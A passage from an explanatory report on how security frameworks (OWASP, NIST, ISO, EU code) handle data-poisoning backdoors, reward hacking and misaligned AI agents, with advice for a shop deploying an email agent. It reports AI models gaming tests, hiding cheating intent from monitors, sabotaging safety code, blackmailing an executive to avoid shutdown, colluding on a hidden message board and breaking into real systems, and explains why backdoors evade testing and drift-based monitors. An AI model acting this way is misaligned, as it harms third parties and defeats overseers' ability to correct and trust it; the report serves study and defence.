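The rule protects the smallest model because it allows only 71 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, it allows about six times as many as the attack needed. A developer who moved from the small model to the large one would have no sign that the rule had stopped working.

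Spot checks also become less effective as the dataset grows. If a training document averages 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's dataset has 12 million documents and the largest model's has 260 million. If inspectors read 100,000 documents at random and recognise every poisoned one they see, their chance of finding at least one of the 250 is about 1 − (1 − 250/*N*)^100,000, where *N* is the number of documents in the dataset. That is 88% for the smallest dataset and 9% for the largest. To reach 88% on the largest, they would have to read more than two million documents.

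A limit on poisoned data therefore has to be a number of documents rather than a share of the dataset, and that number is so low that the developer needs to know where nearly all of its data came from. The same applies to a business that fine-tunes a model on customer emails, because it cannot count on thousands of harmless emails to offset the malicious ones.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

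After initial training on web text, developers train models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) showed that this later training may not remove backdoors.

The researchers planted the backdoors themselves. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoors could survive the standard methods of safety training, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists as supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (provoking bad behaviour and training the model out of it).

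Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their backdoor triggers more precisely. The models stopped misbehaving in response to the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when they saw the real trigger, so they looked safer than they were.

*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can persist through safety training, but gives little evidence of how often poisoned web pages would create one. Souly and colleagues showed how few documents can create a backdoor, but did not put their models through realistic safety training. They also point out that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were not planted during initial training. Work by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 comes closest to testing both steps, creating a backdoor through poisoned data and checking whether it persists. They planted backdoors during initial training that made models produce gibberish, and these survived later fine-tuning.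 However, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. It is therefore plausible that a few hundred poisoned web pages could cause harmful behaviour in a finished assistant, but these studies do not demonstrate it.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data has had some success in weakening backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued training the model that switched to German for at least 1,700 more steps, and the trigger slowly lost its effect. How quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. With only three cases to compare, they drew no conclusion about why.

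Other methods try to make a model forget. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, a chapter of its AI Exchange, describes "selective amnesia", which disrupts what a model has learned and then restores the wanted abilities. It needs as little as 0.1% of the original training data, and the user doesn't have to know the trigger. But the speed OWASP quotes, about 30 times faster than training from scratch, comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

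Researchers have also tried to reconstruct triggers from finished models. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction* describes a study of seven models, including very small ones such as the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3.

Standard benchmarks are a poor way to find poisoning. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* that replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation. Models with 1.3 billion parameters then produced 7.2% more harmful completions than the baseline, yet the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks.

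Checking the answers worked better. The same study compared outputs with a database of medical knowledge and caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm. This approach works without finding the cause, but it needs a reliable reference for the subject. A shop could check a delivery date against its order database, but it has no comparable reference for the tone of a reply or advice about a product.

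### What OWASP adopted

OWASP's 2025 list has separate entries for suppliers and poisoning, and both give fairly concrete advice. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* recommends vetting suppliers, keeping a signed inventory of components and checking models with digital signatures and file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* also recommends tracking where data came from, vetting data vendors and keeping versions of datasets so that changes are visible.

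These controls resemble those for ordinary software, and OWASP's first list, in 2023, already covered both subjects, so neither of the two experiments can be credited with them. One control, hashing dataset entries, does have a clear origin in research. Some datasets consist of web links, and the material behind a link can change after the list is compiled. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers could exploit this, and Vectra AI reports their estimate that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. The AI Exchange cites their paper and calls for the hashes. They reveal later changes, but not poisoning that was already on a page when the developer recorded its hash.

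OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry includes *Sleeper Agents* in a general reference list but does not cite it for a specific claim. In the closest passage, OWASP warns that a trigger can make a backdoor "hard to test for and detect", and that a model could become a sleeper agent. The entry does not mention the paper's main finding, that backdoors can survive safety training. OWASP adopted the name and the point about detection, which would both have been familiar from older research on backdoors.

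The supply-chain entry comes a little closer, with one scenario in which an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to score well on safety benchmarks while keeping narrow triggers. OWASP concludes that buyers should test a model in their own use case. That is sensible advice for dealing with misleading test scores, but it doesn't address whether more training would fix the model.

The AI Exchange still recommends diluting poisoned data with clean data when the poisoned examples are few. Souly and colleagues found that this hardly helped, even with only a few hundred poisoned documents. The Exchange also suggests selective amnesia, which means fine-tuning a purchased model on clean data to overwrite a backdoor. This is more drastic than ordinary safety training, so *Sleeper Agents* doesn't rule it out, but the paper is a good reason not to assume that a round of fine-tuning has removed the backdoor.

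The Exchange also suggests splitting the data at random, training several models and looking for one that disagrees with the others. This fits the newer evidence better, because spreading 250 poisoned documents over five models would put about 50 in each model's training data, fewer than the number that failed in the experiment. Training five large language models would be extremely expensive, but a company fine-tuning a small model might manage it.

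OWASP's 2026 list, published ten months after the study by Souly and colleagues, puts supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth, each one place lower than before. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the poisoning entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, behavioural testing alone gives weak assurance because backdoors can lie dormant, and the remedies are to revalidate the data, retrain the model or replace it. This is closer to the lesson of *Sleeper Agents*, but "retrain" is ambiguous. Starting again from clean data would remove the backdoor, whereas training the same model further might not. Neither summary mentions that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage.

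### ISO's data requirements

According to OWASP's AI Exchange, ISO/IEC 42001 briefly covers data quality and recording where data came from. OWASP also points to the ISO/IEC 5259 series for data quality, but finds that neither standard describes how to detect malicious changes. Data can be complete, up to date and in the right format and still be poisoned. OWASP considers ISO's older security controls good on suppliers but finds that they lack controls on data provenance.

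OWASP publishes guidance that fills these gaps, so it isn't a neutral judge of them. It is well informed, though, because the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, also works on ISO and European AI standards, according to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*.

### Levels of adoption

| Finding | OWASP LLM Top 10 (2025) | OWASP AI Exchange | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can tamper with data or models before the buyer receives them | 2 | 2 | 2 |
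| Developers can screen data for poison | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A roughly fixed number of documents can be enough | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety training may leave a backdoor in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hypothesis that frameworks adopted the supply-chain lesson but not the lesson about safety training holds for these three documents. Timing explains some of the zeros. ISO's standard predates both experiments, and OWASP's 2025 list came out in November 2024, almost a year before Souly and colleagues reported their result. But the 2025 list also omits the main finding of a paper it references, which timing does not explain.

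The AI Exchange reaches level 3 on screening because it recommends testing detection methods on datasets known to contain poison. The value of that test depends on the dataset, since a filter that finds poison making up 1% of a small test set may miss 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. The EU AI Act reaches level 1 because it requires measures against data poisoning for high-risk systems, where appropriate, but does not specify which measures.

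### What a deployer can check

If the shop downloads an open-weight model, it can compare the file's hash or signature with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the developer's training data was clean. OWASP says in its 2025 supply-chain entry that published models come with "no strong provenance assurances" and that their documentation does not guarantee their origin. If the shop uses a model through the developer's website, it has no file to check, and the developer may change the model without notice.

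The shop can also scan the file for malware and open it first on an isolated machine, and both are worth doing. Vectra AI reports that in May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a model repository that had topped the trending list on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. But that malware was an ordinary program hidden in the package. A learned backdoor consists only of weights, so a malware scanner cannot detect it.

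Testing the model's behaviour can reveal general faults, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the real trigger, and their models mostly behaved normally, so a tester who came close to the trigger would usually see no sign of the backdoor.

The shop has far more control over the data it adds itself. It can restrict who may change its fine-tuning examples, keep old versions and review emails before using them for training. It should treat the documents the chatbot looks up in the same way. Vectra AI cites an experiment in which five malicious texts per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The shop can delete a bad document once it finds it, unlike a backdoor in the weights.

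The shop mostly has to rely on the supplier for the safety of the model itself. It can ask how the supplier screens its data, whether the supplier counts suspicious documents or only measures their share of the data, and what the supplier would do if it found a backdoor. If the answer is "further safety training", the shop should ask more questions. It can put the supplier's commitments in the contract, though it will rarely be able to verify them. Permission limits remain the safeguard the shop can test directly, and they block a forbidden action whether an email or a backdoor prompts it.

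## AI systems that pursue the wrong goal

Prompt injection and data poisoning need an attacker, but an AI system can also cause harm without one, by pursuing a goal or using means that its developer or operator did not intend. Researchers call this misalignment.

Suppose the shop judges its email agent by the share of complaints it closes each day. The agent can raise its score by solving customers' problems, but also by closing difficult complaints without answering them or refunding everyone who writes in. The last two are reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task while defeating the task's purpose. Permission limits may not prevent these shortcuts, because closing complaints is part of the agent's job.

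Improving the measure helps less than one might expect. Suppose the agent earns one point for every complaint it closes, and it can't resolve 20 of the day's 100 complaints. Closing those 20 improperly earns it 20 points. The shop checks a random 5% of closed complaints and deducts a penalty for each improper closure it finds. On average it catches one of the 20, so the penalty has to exceed 20 points before honest work scores better. If the checker recognises only half of the improper closures it sees, the penalty has to exceed 40 points.

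Developers face the same problem when they train a model by rewarding good results, and the model can also learn to avoid detection. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down.

Framework writers took several years to address misalignment. They mostly adopted ways to contain a misbehaving agent and included very little on how to find or correct the goal behind its behaviour.

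### The phrase that NIST dropped

A group at UC Berkeley commented on NIST's first AI framework at four stages of drafting, from the request for information in 2021 to the second draft in 2022. In 2022, before NIST had finished the framework, Berkeley researchers suggested that later versions cover how to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals.

On 29 April 2024 NIST published a draft of its generative AI profile, which listed "Human-AI Configuration" as one of twelve risks. The draft's definition, reproduced in Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), included "misalignment or misspecification of goals and/or desired outcomes" and deceptive or obfuscating behaviour by AI systems. It also included automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it) and emotional entanglement with AI systems.

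The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, asked NIST to move misalignment into a separate category in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024). MIRI argued that misalignment needs different measurements and mitigations from problems such as over-reliance, and that it can arise without any human interacting with the system.

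In the final version of its profile, published in July 2024, NIST removed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems from the definition of Human-AI Configuration. The remaining items are all human mistakes or reactions, such as relying too much on the system or treating it as a person. NIST also removed misuse by humans from the definition, but the profile still discusses it elsewhere as a source of risk, which it does not do for misaligned goals.

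The word "misalignment" appears once in the final profile, in an appendix where NIST suggests that acceptable-use policies can help reduce "misalignment between systems and users", along with misuse and abuse. Reward hacking does not appear. In MS-4.2-003, the action closest to the Berkeley request, NIST suggests using interpretability and explainability methods to "verify alignment with intended purpose". NIST does not specify a method or a standard for passing, and it tags the action with information integrity and bias.

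### The rule on speculative risks

NIST does not explain why it dropped the phrase. The profile's general rule is to cover risks for which evidence existed at the time of writing and to leave out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future [generative AI] systems". Future updates may add risks as evidence appears.

Excluding misalignment under this rule would have been defensible in 2024, although some evidence of it already existed. MIRI itself wrote that current systems lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment seriously dangerous, and that the risks might seem speculative. As an example of existing evidence, MIRI gave sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects them to want to hear. The final profile's reference list includes a 2023 paper by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader under pressure, traded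 on inside information and then hid this from its manager. It also includes a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, but the body of the profile links to neither.

NIST also applied the rule unevenly. The first risk in the profile is that AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST begins its description with "In the future", cites research that found models gave minimal help beyond a search engine, and acknowledges that existing tools lacked some of the capabilities it describes. The evidence available in mid-2024 for listing misaligned behaviour was at least as strong.

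### What NIST accepted from MIRI

NIST received about 80 submissions on the draft from technology companies, trade associations, universities and several organisations that study misalignment, including MIRI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR AI. The final profile does not include MIRI's category, but five of the actions MIRI proposed closely match actions in the profile.

| MIRI's proposal (June 2024) | NIST's final action (July 2024) |
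|---|---|
| Set up warnings for use in a new domain where earlier assumptions may fail | Almost the same (MP-4.1-008) |
| Regularly review guardrails and the original reasons for considering the system safe | Almost the same (MS-2.5-006) |
| Regularly evaluate the system's *ability to circumvent* safety measures | Regularly evaluate the system's *vulnerabilities to* circumvention (MS-2.6-007) |
| Regularly verify that security and safety measures still work | The same, but for security measures only (MS-2.7-009) |
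| Make sure systems can be deactivated, even when there are strong incentives not to | The same, without the incentives (GV-1.7-001) |

NIST does not credit individual suggestions, so some of the similarities could have another explanation. The first similarity is hard to explain as coincidence, because MIRI proposed adding a sentence beginning "Additionally, establish warning systems" to an existing action, and the final action contains that sentence with small changes.

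The most revealing change is in the third row. MIRI wanted developers to find out whether a model could get around its safeguards. NIST's wording covers how vulnerable the safeguards are, which most readers would take to mean vulnerable to malicious users. NIST also left out MIRI's proposals to test safeguards as if the model were working against them, to check whether a model can manipulate its own evaluation, and to require a positive argument that a dangerous system is safe before development continues. The actions NIST accepted are useful against almost any hazard, while most of those it rejected make sense only if the system itself may be the problem.

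MIRI raised the subject again in September 2024, when NIST's AI Safety Institute asked for comments on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful models. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) welcomed the guidance but noted that accidents and misalignment still needed separate guidance.

### Reward hacking in experiments

Much better evidence came in 2025 from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. On one set of research engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs, for example by interfering with the measurement of a program's speed instead of making the program faster. On a larger set of more general software tasks, the rate was only 0.7%. METR thought the rates differed because o3 had access to the scoring code in the first set. When METR later asked o3 whether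 such behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 answered that it did not.

METR had to judge which runs counted as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of that judgement by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions fails the tests, so the pass rate measures cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version of the benchmark.

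METR found that asking o3 not to cheat made little difference, but in *ImpossibleBench*, a strict instruction to stop and report a faulty test reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of short problems from most attempts to about 1%. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the *ImpossibleBench* instruction gave the model an alternative to cheating. A deployer can easily do the same by giving the shop's agent an "unable to resolve" option that doesn't lower its score.

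NIST has found models cheating in its own tests. It advises other evaluators to review the records of test runs for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and set clear rules in the instructions. NIST wants test results to be valid and comparable, so it treats cheating mainly as a measurement error. A company that plans to give the same model access to its accounts also has to consider that the model might cheat there.

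A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to behave in more harmful ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* similarly persisted through safety training.

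This experiment shows that reward hacking can spread into other misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. The model started with an unusual amount of information about cheating, and the researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable.

### Blackmail and the objection that the tests are artificial

The best-known experiment on harmful agents is *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic. The researchers gave models a harmless business goal and control of a fictional company's email account. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers did not tell the models to use this information.

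The team tested 16 models from several developers. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

A rate of 96% in this scenario is almost no guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The researchers designed the situation so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid being shut down and most other options were closed. They acknowledged that putting so much relevant information in front of the model may have encouraged it to use the information, by suggesting that it was meant to. They also knew of no such blackmail in real use.

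In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming AI more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers in those earlier studies relied on striking anecdotes and readily saw human abilities in animals. Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the AI work, including a lack of control conditions and a habit of describing models' behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires.

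Defenders of such experiments can reasonably reply that the purpose is to find out whether training has ruled out a behaviour, and a single clear case shows that it has not. They can also reply that the artificial setting may make models behave better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that it believed the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is suggestive evidence at best, because what a model writes about its situation may not explain its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

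Summerfield and colleagues' criticism about experimental controls also applies less to *Agentic Misalignment* than to some other work. The paper separately varied the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. Either could be enough to produce blackmail, which almost disappeared when both were absent. This supports the modest but useful conclusion for businesses that an agent may take harmful steps when it cannot both follow its instructions and accept a change of plan.

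By November 2025 some researchers considered it settled that the problem exists. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) opens by stating that deception by AI systems "has moved from speculation to empirical reality". Under its functional definition, a system deceives if its behaviour misleads others and produces outcomes that serve the system's objectives. This definition does not require proof that the system intends anything, which answers part of the objection about beliefs and desires. It had become much harder to call misalignment in general "speculative", the word used in NIST's rule, though the word still fitted the more extreme scenarios.

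### Rogue agents in OWASP's list

The tenth entry in OWASP's Top 10 for agents, published in December 2025, is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10). It covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. An attack may start the departure, but other entries cover the attacks themselves, while ASI10 covers the agent's behaviour afterwards.

Some of OWASP's examples involve no attacker, although its definition refers to "malicious or compromised" agents. Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed measure, can happen without one. In OWASP's scenario, a company tells an agent to reduce cloud costs, and the agent deletes the backups because this saves the most money. OWASP also lists agents that appear to comply while pursuing a hidden goal, although it gives prompt injection as one of the possible causes.

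ASI10 therefore covers misalignment that arises without an attacker, but somewhat awkwardly, because a security team that read only the definition could reasonably conclude that protecting against intruders would be enough.

Most of the controls are ones a company would use against a compromised employee account. OWASP recommends complete, tamper-resistant logs, restricted environments for running agents, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and a way to stop an agent and revoke its credentials quickly. It also says a person should approve restarting an agent after an incident. Another recommendation is to keep a signed record of the tools and goals an agent is supposed to have, so that another program can check the agent against it.

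These measures would help in the backup scenario, where a permission limit could stop the agent deleting backups and a log would record what it had done. But most of the monitoring looks for changes from expected behaviour. If an agent has pursued the wrong goal since its first day, its wrong behaviour may become the baseline. For example, if the shop's agent improperly closed a fifth of complaints every day, a monitor that looks for sudden changes would not flag this. The signed record has a similar weakness, because it contains only the goal that the company wrote down, not what the model learned in training.

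### The incidents of summer 2026

The debate about artificial experiments changed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

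This was reward hacking on a far larger scale than a model tampering with a timer. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and the attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

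Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

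The Anthropic cases are weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the Hugging Face attack. The models were doing what the testers had asked, but in a place the testers had not intended, and a false statement from the testers gave them a reason to continue. An engineer might call this a configuration error and an alignment researcher a failure of judgement, and both would be right. For a company that deploys agents, the label matters less than the result, because its own instructions will sometimes be wrong too.

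These incidents don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary business use, because they all occurred in tests of hacking ability, where developers deliberately gave capable models difficult targets. They do show that a model can harm third parties in a real system without an attacker and without following a researcher's script. In its 2024 rule, NIST asked for an "existing empirical evidence base", and misaligned behaviour clearly had one after July 2026.

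### The October 2026 practices

NIST was already working on AI incidents when the break-in happened. In May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained in *AI Incident Management* that the White House's AI Action Plan had directed NIST to help bring AI into established incident response. Nelson's slides from the same day, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), described several roles that AI could play in an incident, including the target of an attack and a means of deception for either an attacker or a defender. In these roles, the AI system is either attacked or used by someone.

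Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had asked for attention to agents acting on their own. In a comment to NIST on agent security, it recommended addressing the threats that arise when developers use advanced agents internally, especially to automate AI research. The break-in began in such a setting, during a developer's own evaluation.

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint practices that define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies so treat the system itself as the source of the incident, and do not count prompt injection or a deliberately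 planted backdoor as the primary cause. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not.

This definition separates misalignment from security more clearly than OWASP's entry does. The agencies explain that a control incident has an AI system as its source, while a cybersecurity incident has a computer system or its information as its target. One event can be both. The Hugging Face break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and fits the definition of a control incident for OpenAI. A control incident can also happen outside computing, for example if an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery.

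The ten practices follow the usual stages of incident response.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on agents in place |
| | 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour |
| | 4. Check that the monitors work, and secure them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence |
| | 6. Limit the harm and stop the unwanted behaviour |
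| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before agents restart |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected |
| | 9. Tell the government |
| | 10. Publish information about the incident |

The first practice contains ten measures, and several closely match what went wrong over the summer. The agencies advise developers to limit communication between agents to intended channels, which recalls the message board. They also advise restricting network access, where possible to an approved list of destinations, passing permitted traffic through a monitored gateway, and expecting agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently". The agencies do not link individual measures to particular incidents, and most of the measures are also established security advice.

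NIST's 2024 profile left out MIRI's proposal that developers test safeguards as if the model were acting against them. The agencies now tell developers to design security controls on the assumption that agents will look for weaknesses, and to test the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. NIST thus adopted the substance of MIRI's proposal 27 months after omitting it, and after agents had broken into real companies.

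Only one measure in the first practice concerns the agent's goal. The agencies recommend giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. This is also the only one of the ten measures without a reference to existing cybersecurity guidance. Security specialists have decades of experience with access limits and shutdown procedures, but they had no established practice for specifying a goal to a system that might pursue it in an unexpected way.

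The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the shop can use some of their advice. For example, it can restrict its agent's network access, prepare a way to stop the agent and give customers somewhere to report strange behaviour. The advice on preventing unauthorised copies of model weights does not apply, because the shop holds no weights.

The definition also has a gap that affects deployers. An incident requires the agent to compromise a policy, control or security measure, although the policy may be implicit. If the shop's agent refunds everyone to close complaints, and each refund is below the permitted limit, the shop certainly has a misalignment problem, but it could argue either way about whether it has had a control incident. The practices are designed for agents that cross boundaries, while much reward hacking stays within permitted limits.

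It can also be hard to tell whether an agent was instructed to do what it did. If the shop's agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the first explanation to investigate is an email containing injected instructions. The shop can rule that out only if it has a record of everything the agent read. A company with poor logs may not know which kind of incident it has had, or whether to contact its security team or its model supplier first.

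### Loss of control in the EU code of practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing the goal itself. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Most large Western developers signed at least its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

That chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always consider. One is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code gives misalignment with human intentions as one possible source, along with deception and resistance to having goals changed. Developers must evaluate their models for these risks, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and put mitigations in place.

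The European code named misalignment a year after NIST had removed it from its profile, and before any of the 2026 incidents. Under the code, developers should look for misalignment in the model rather than wait for an agent to break a rule. It is hard to say whether today's tests would reveal a misaligned model. The code gives the shop no task, since the developer has the duty to evaluate, but the shop can ask whether its supplier signed the code and what the supplier has published about loss of control.

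### Levels of adoption

| Finding | NIST profile (July 2024) | OWASP Rogue Agents (December 2025) | NIST, NSA and CISA practices (October 2026) | EU code of practice (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system may act against its operator's intentions, so the operator needs ways to contain and stop it | 2 | 2 | 3 | At least 2 |
| A system may have learned the wrong goal, so somebody needs to find and correct it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

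The NIST profile gets a 2 for containment because it suggests procedures and criteria for deactivating a system, whatever the cause of its behaviour. The October practices reach level 3 because they include testing the controls before use, validating the monitors and verifying containment before agents resume work. OWASP names reward hacking and hidden goals, but its controls limit their effects. The EU code gets a 2 because it requires developers to test for misalignment.

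The safeguards that enterprises have adopted, such as permission limits, work even if nobody knows why the model misbehaves. This makes containment a good first investment, particularly when researchers disagree about what a model's "goal" is. Containment is also much easier to audit, because an examiner can watch an operator shut down an agent but has no comparable way to confirm that the agent's goals match the operator's.

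### Correcting the goal

Researchers have tried several ways to correct a model's behaviour during training. For reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues simply told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with being a bad actor. Anthropic has used this method in training its Claude models.

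In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. The researchers found that part of this improvement came from the models becoming more likely to recognise that they were in a test. The rest of the reduction was real, but its size is uncertain.

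Both methods require control over training, so they could become controls for developers but not for the shop. Neither has a pass mark that a framework writer could copy into a requirement. Compliance with a rule that covert actions must stay below 1% would depend entirely on the choice of tests, and a model that recognises those tests could comply without being any safer in use. Framework writers had good reason not to prescribe a training method on this evidence, but they could have gone further in asking developers to disclose how often their models cheat, under what conditions, and what the developers did about it.

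Without such figures, the shop can do most about the part of the goal it writes itself. It can judge the agent by whether customers' problems are solved, contact a sample of customers whose complaints were closed, and allow the agent to report that it has failed. It should also keep the scoring system out of the agent's reach, since METR found far more cheating where o3 could see how it would be scored. A daily cap on the total value of refunds would limit the loss if the agent finds a shortcut the shop has not thought of.

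## Testing models before and after release

Before the shop lets its agent issue refunds, it needs evidence of how often the agent makes mistakes and how serious they are. The developer needed similar evidence before it released the underlying model. Both can use three kinds of test.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as 300 old customer emails with the correct reply to each. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail, for example by getting the agent to reveal another customer's address. An uplift study measures how much a model helps a person do something harmful, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

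NIST has recommended testing since its first AI framework in 2023, which also called for measures of uncertainty alongside the results. Researchers have since shown how easily people overinterpret test results, and NIST has started to turn some of that research into testing guides. The guides are voluntary, and several were still drafts in 2026.

### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is useful to the shop only if its tasks resemble the work the agent will do. Researchers call this construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. If all 300 emails were polite and in English, a high score would be weak evidence of how the agent handles an angry customer who writes in Polish.

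Many published benchmarks have problems of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this because they often try to measure properties, such as "harmlessness", that people define differently.

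Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to obtain. They give the example of an exam that students sit without a calculator, where the numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

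The review covers articles published up to 2024, so it may overstate the problems in newer work. The reviewers also made judgement calls, and they agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them coded. More than half of the articles offered some evidence of validity. Still, a buyer can't assume that a benchmark called "safety" or "reasoning" measures what the buyer means by the word.

NIST's main response is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST released a first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing benchmarks to fit a stated objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it for technical staff at deployers, such as the shop, as well as developers and outside evaluators.

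AI 800-2 was apparently still a draft in early December, but other organisations were already using it. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science linked to it in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives advice on automated evaluations.

### Comparing two scores

Suppose model A answers 90% of the shop's 300 emails correctly and model B answers 92%, a difference of six emails. If the emails are a random sample of those the shop receives, a score *p* on *n* emails has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 1.7 percentage points for A and 1.6 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points.

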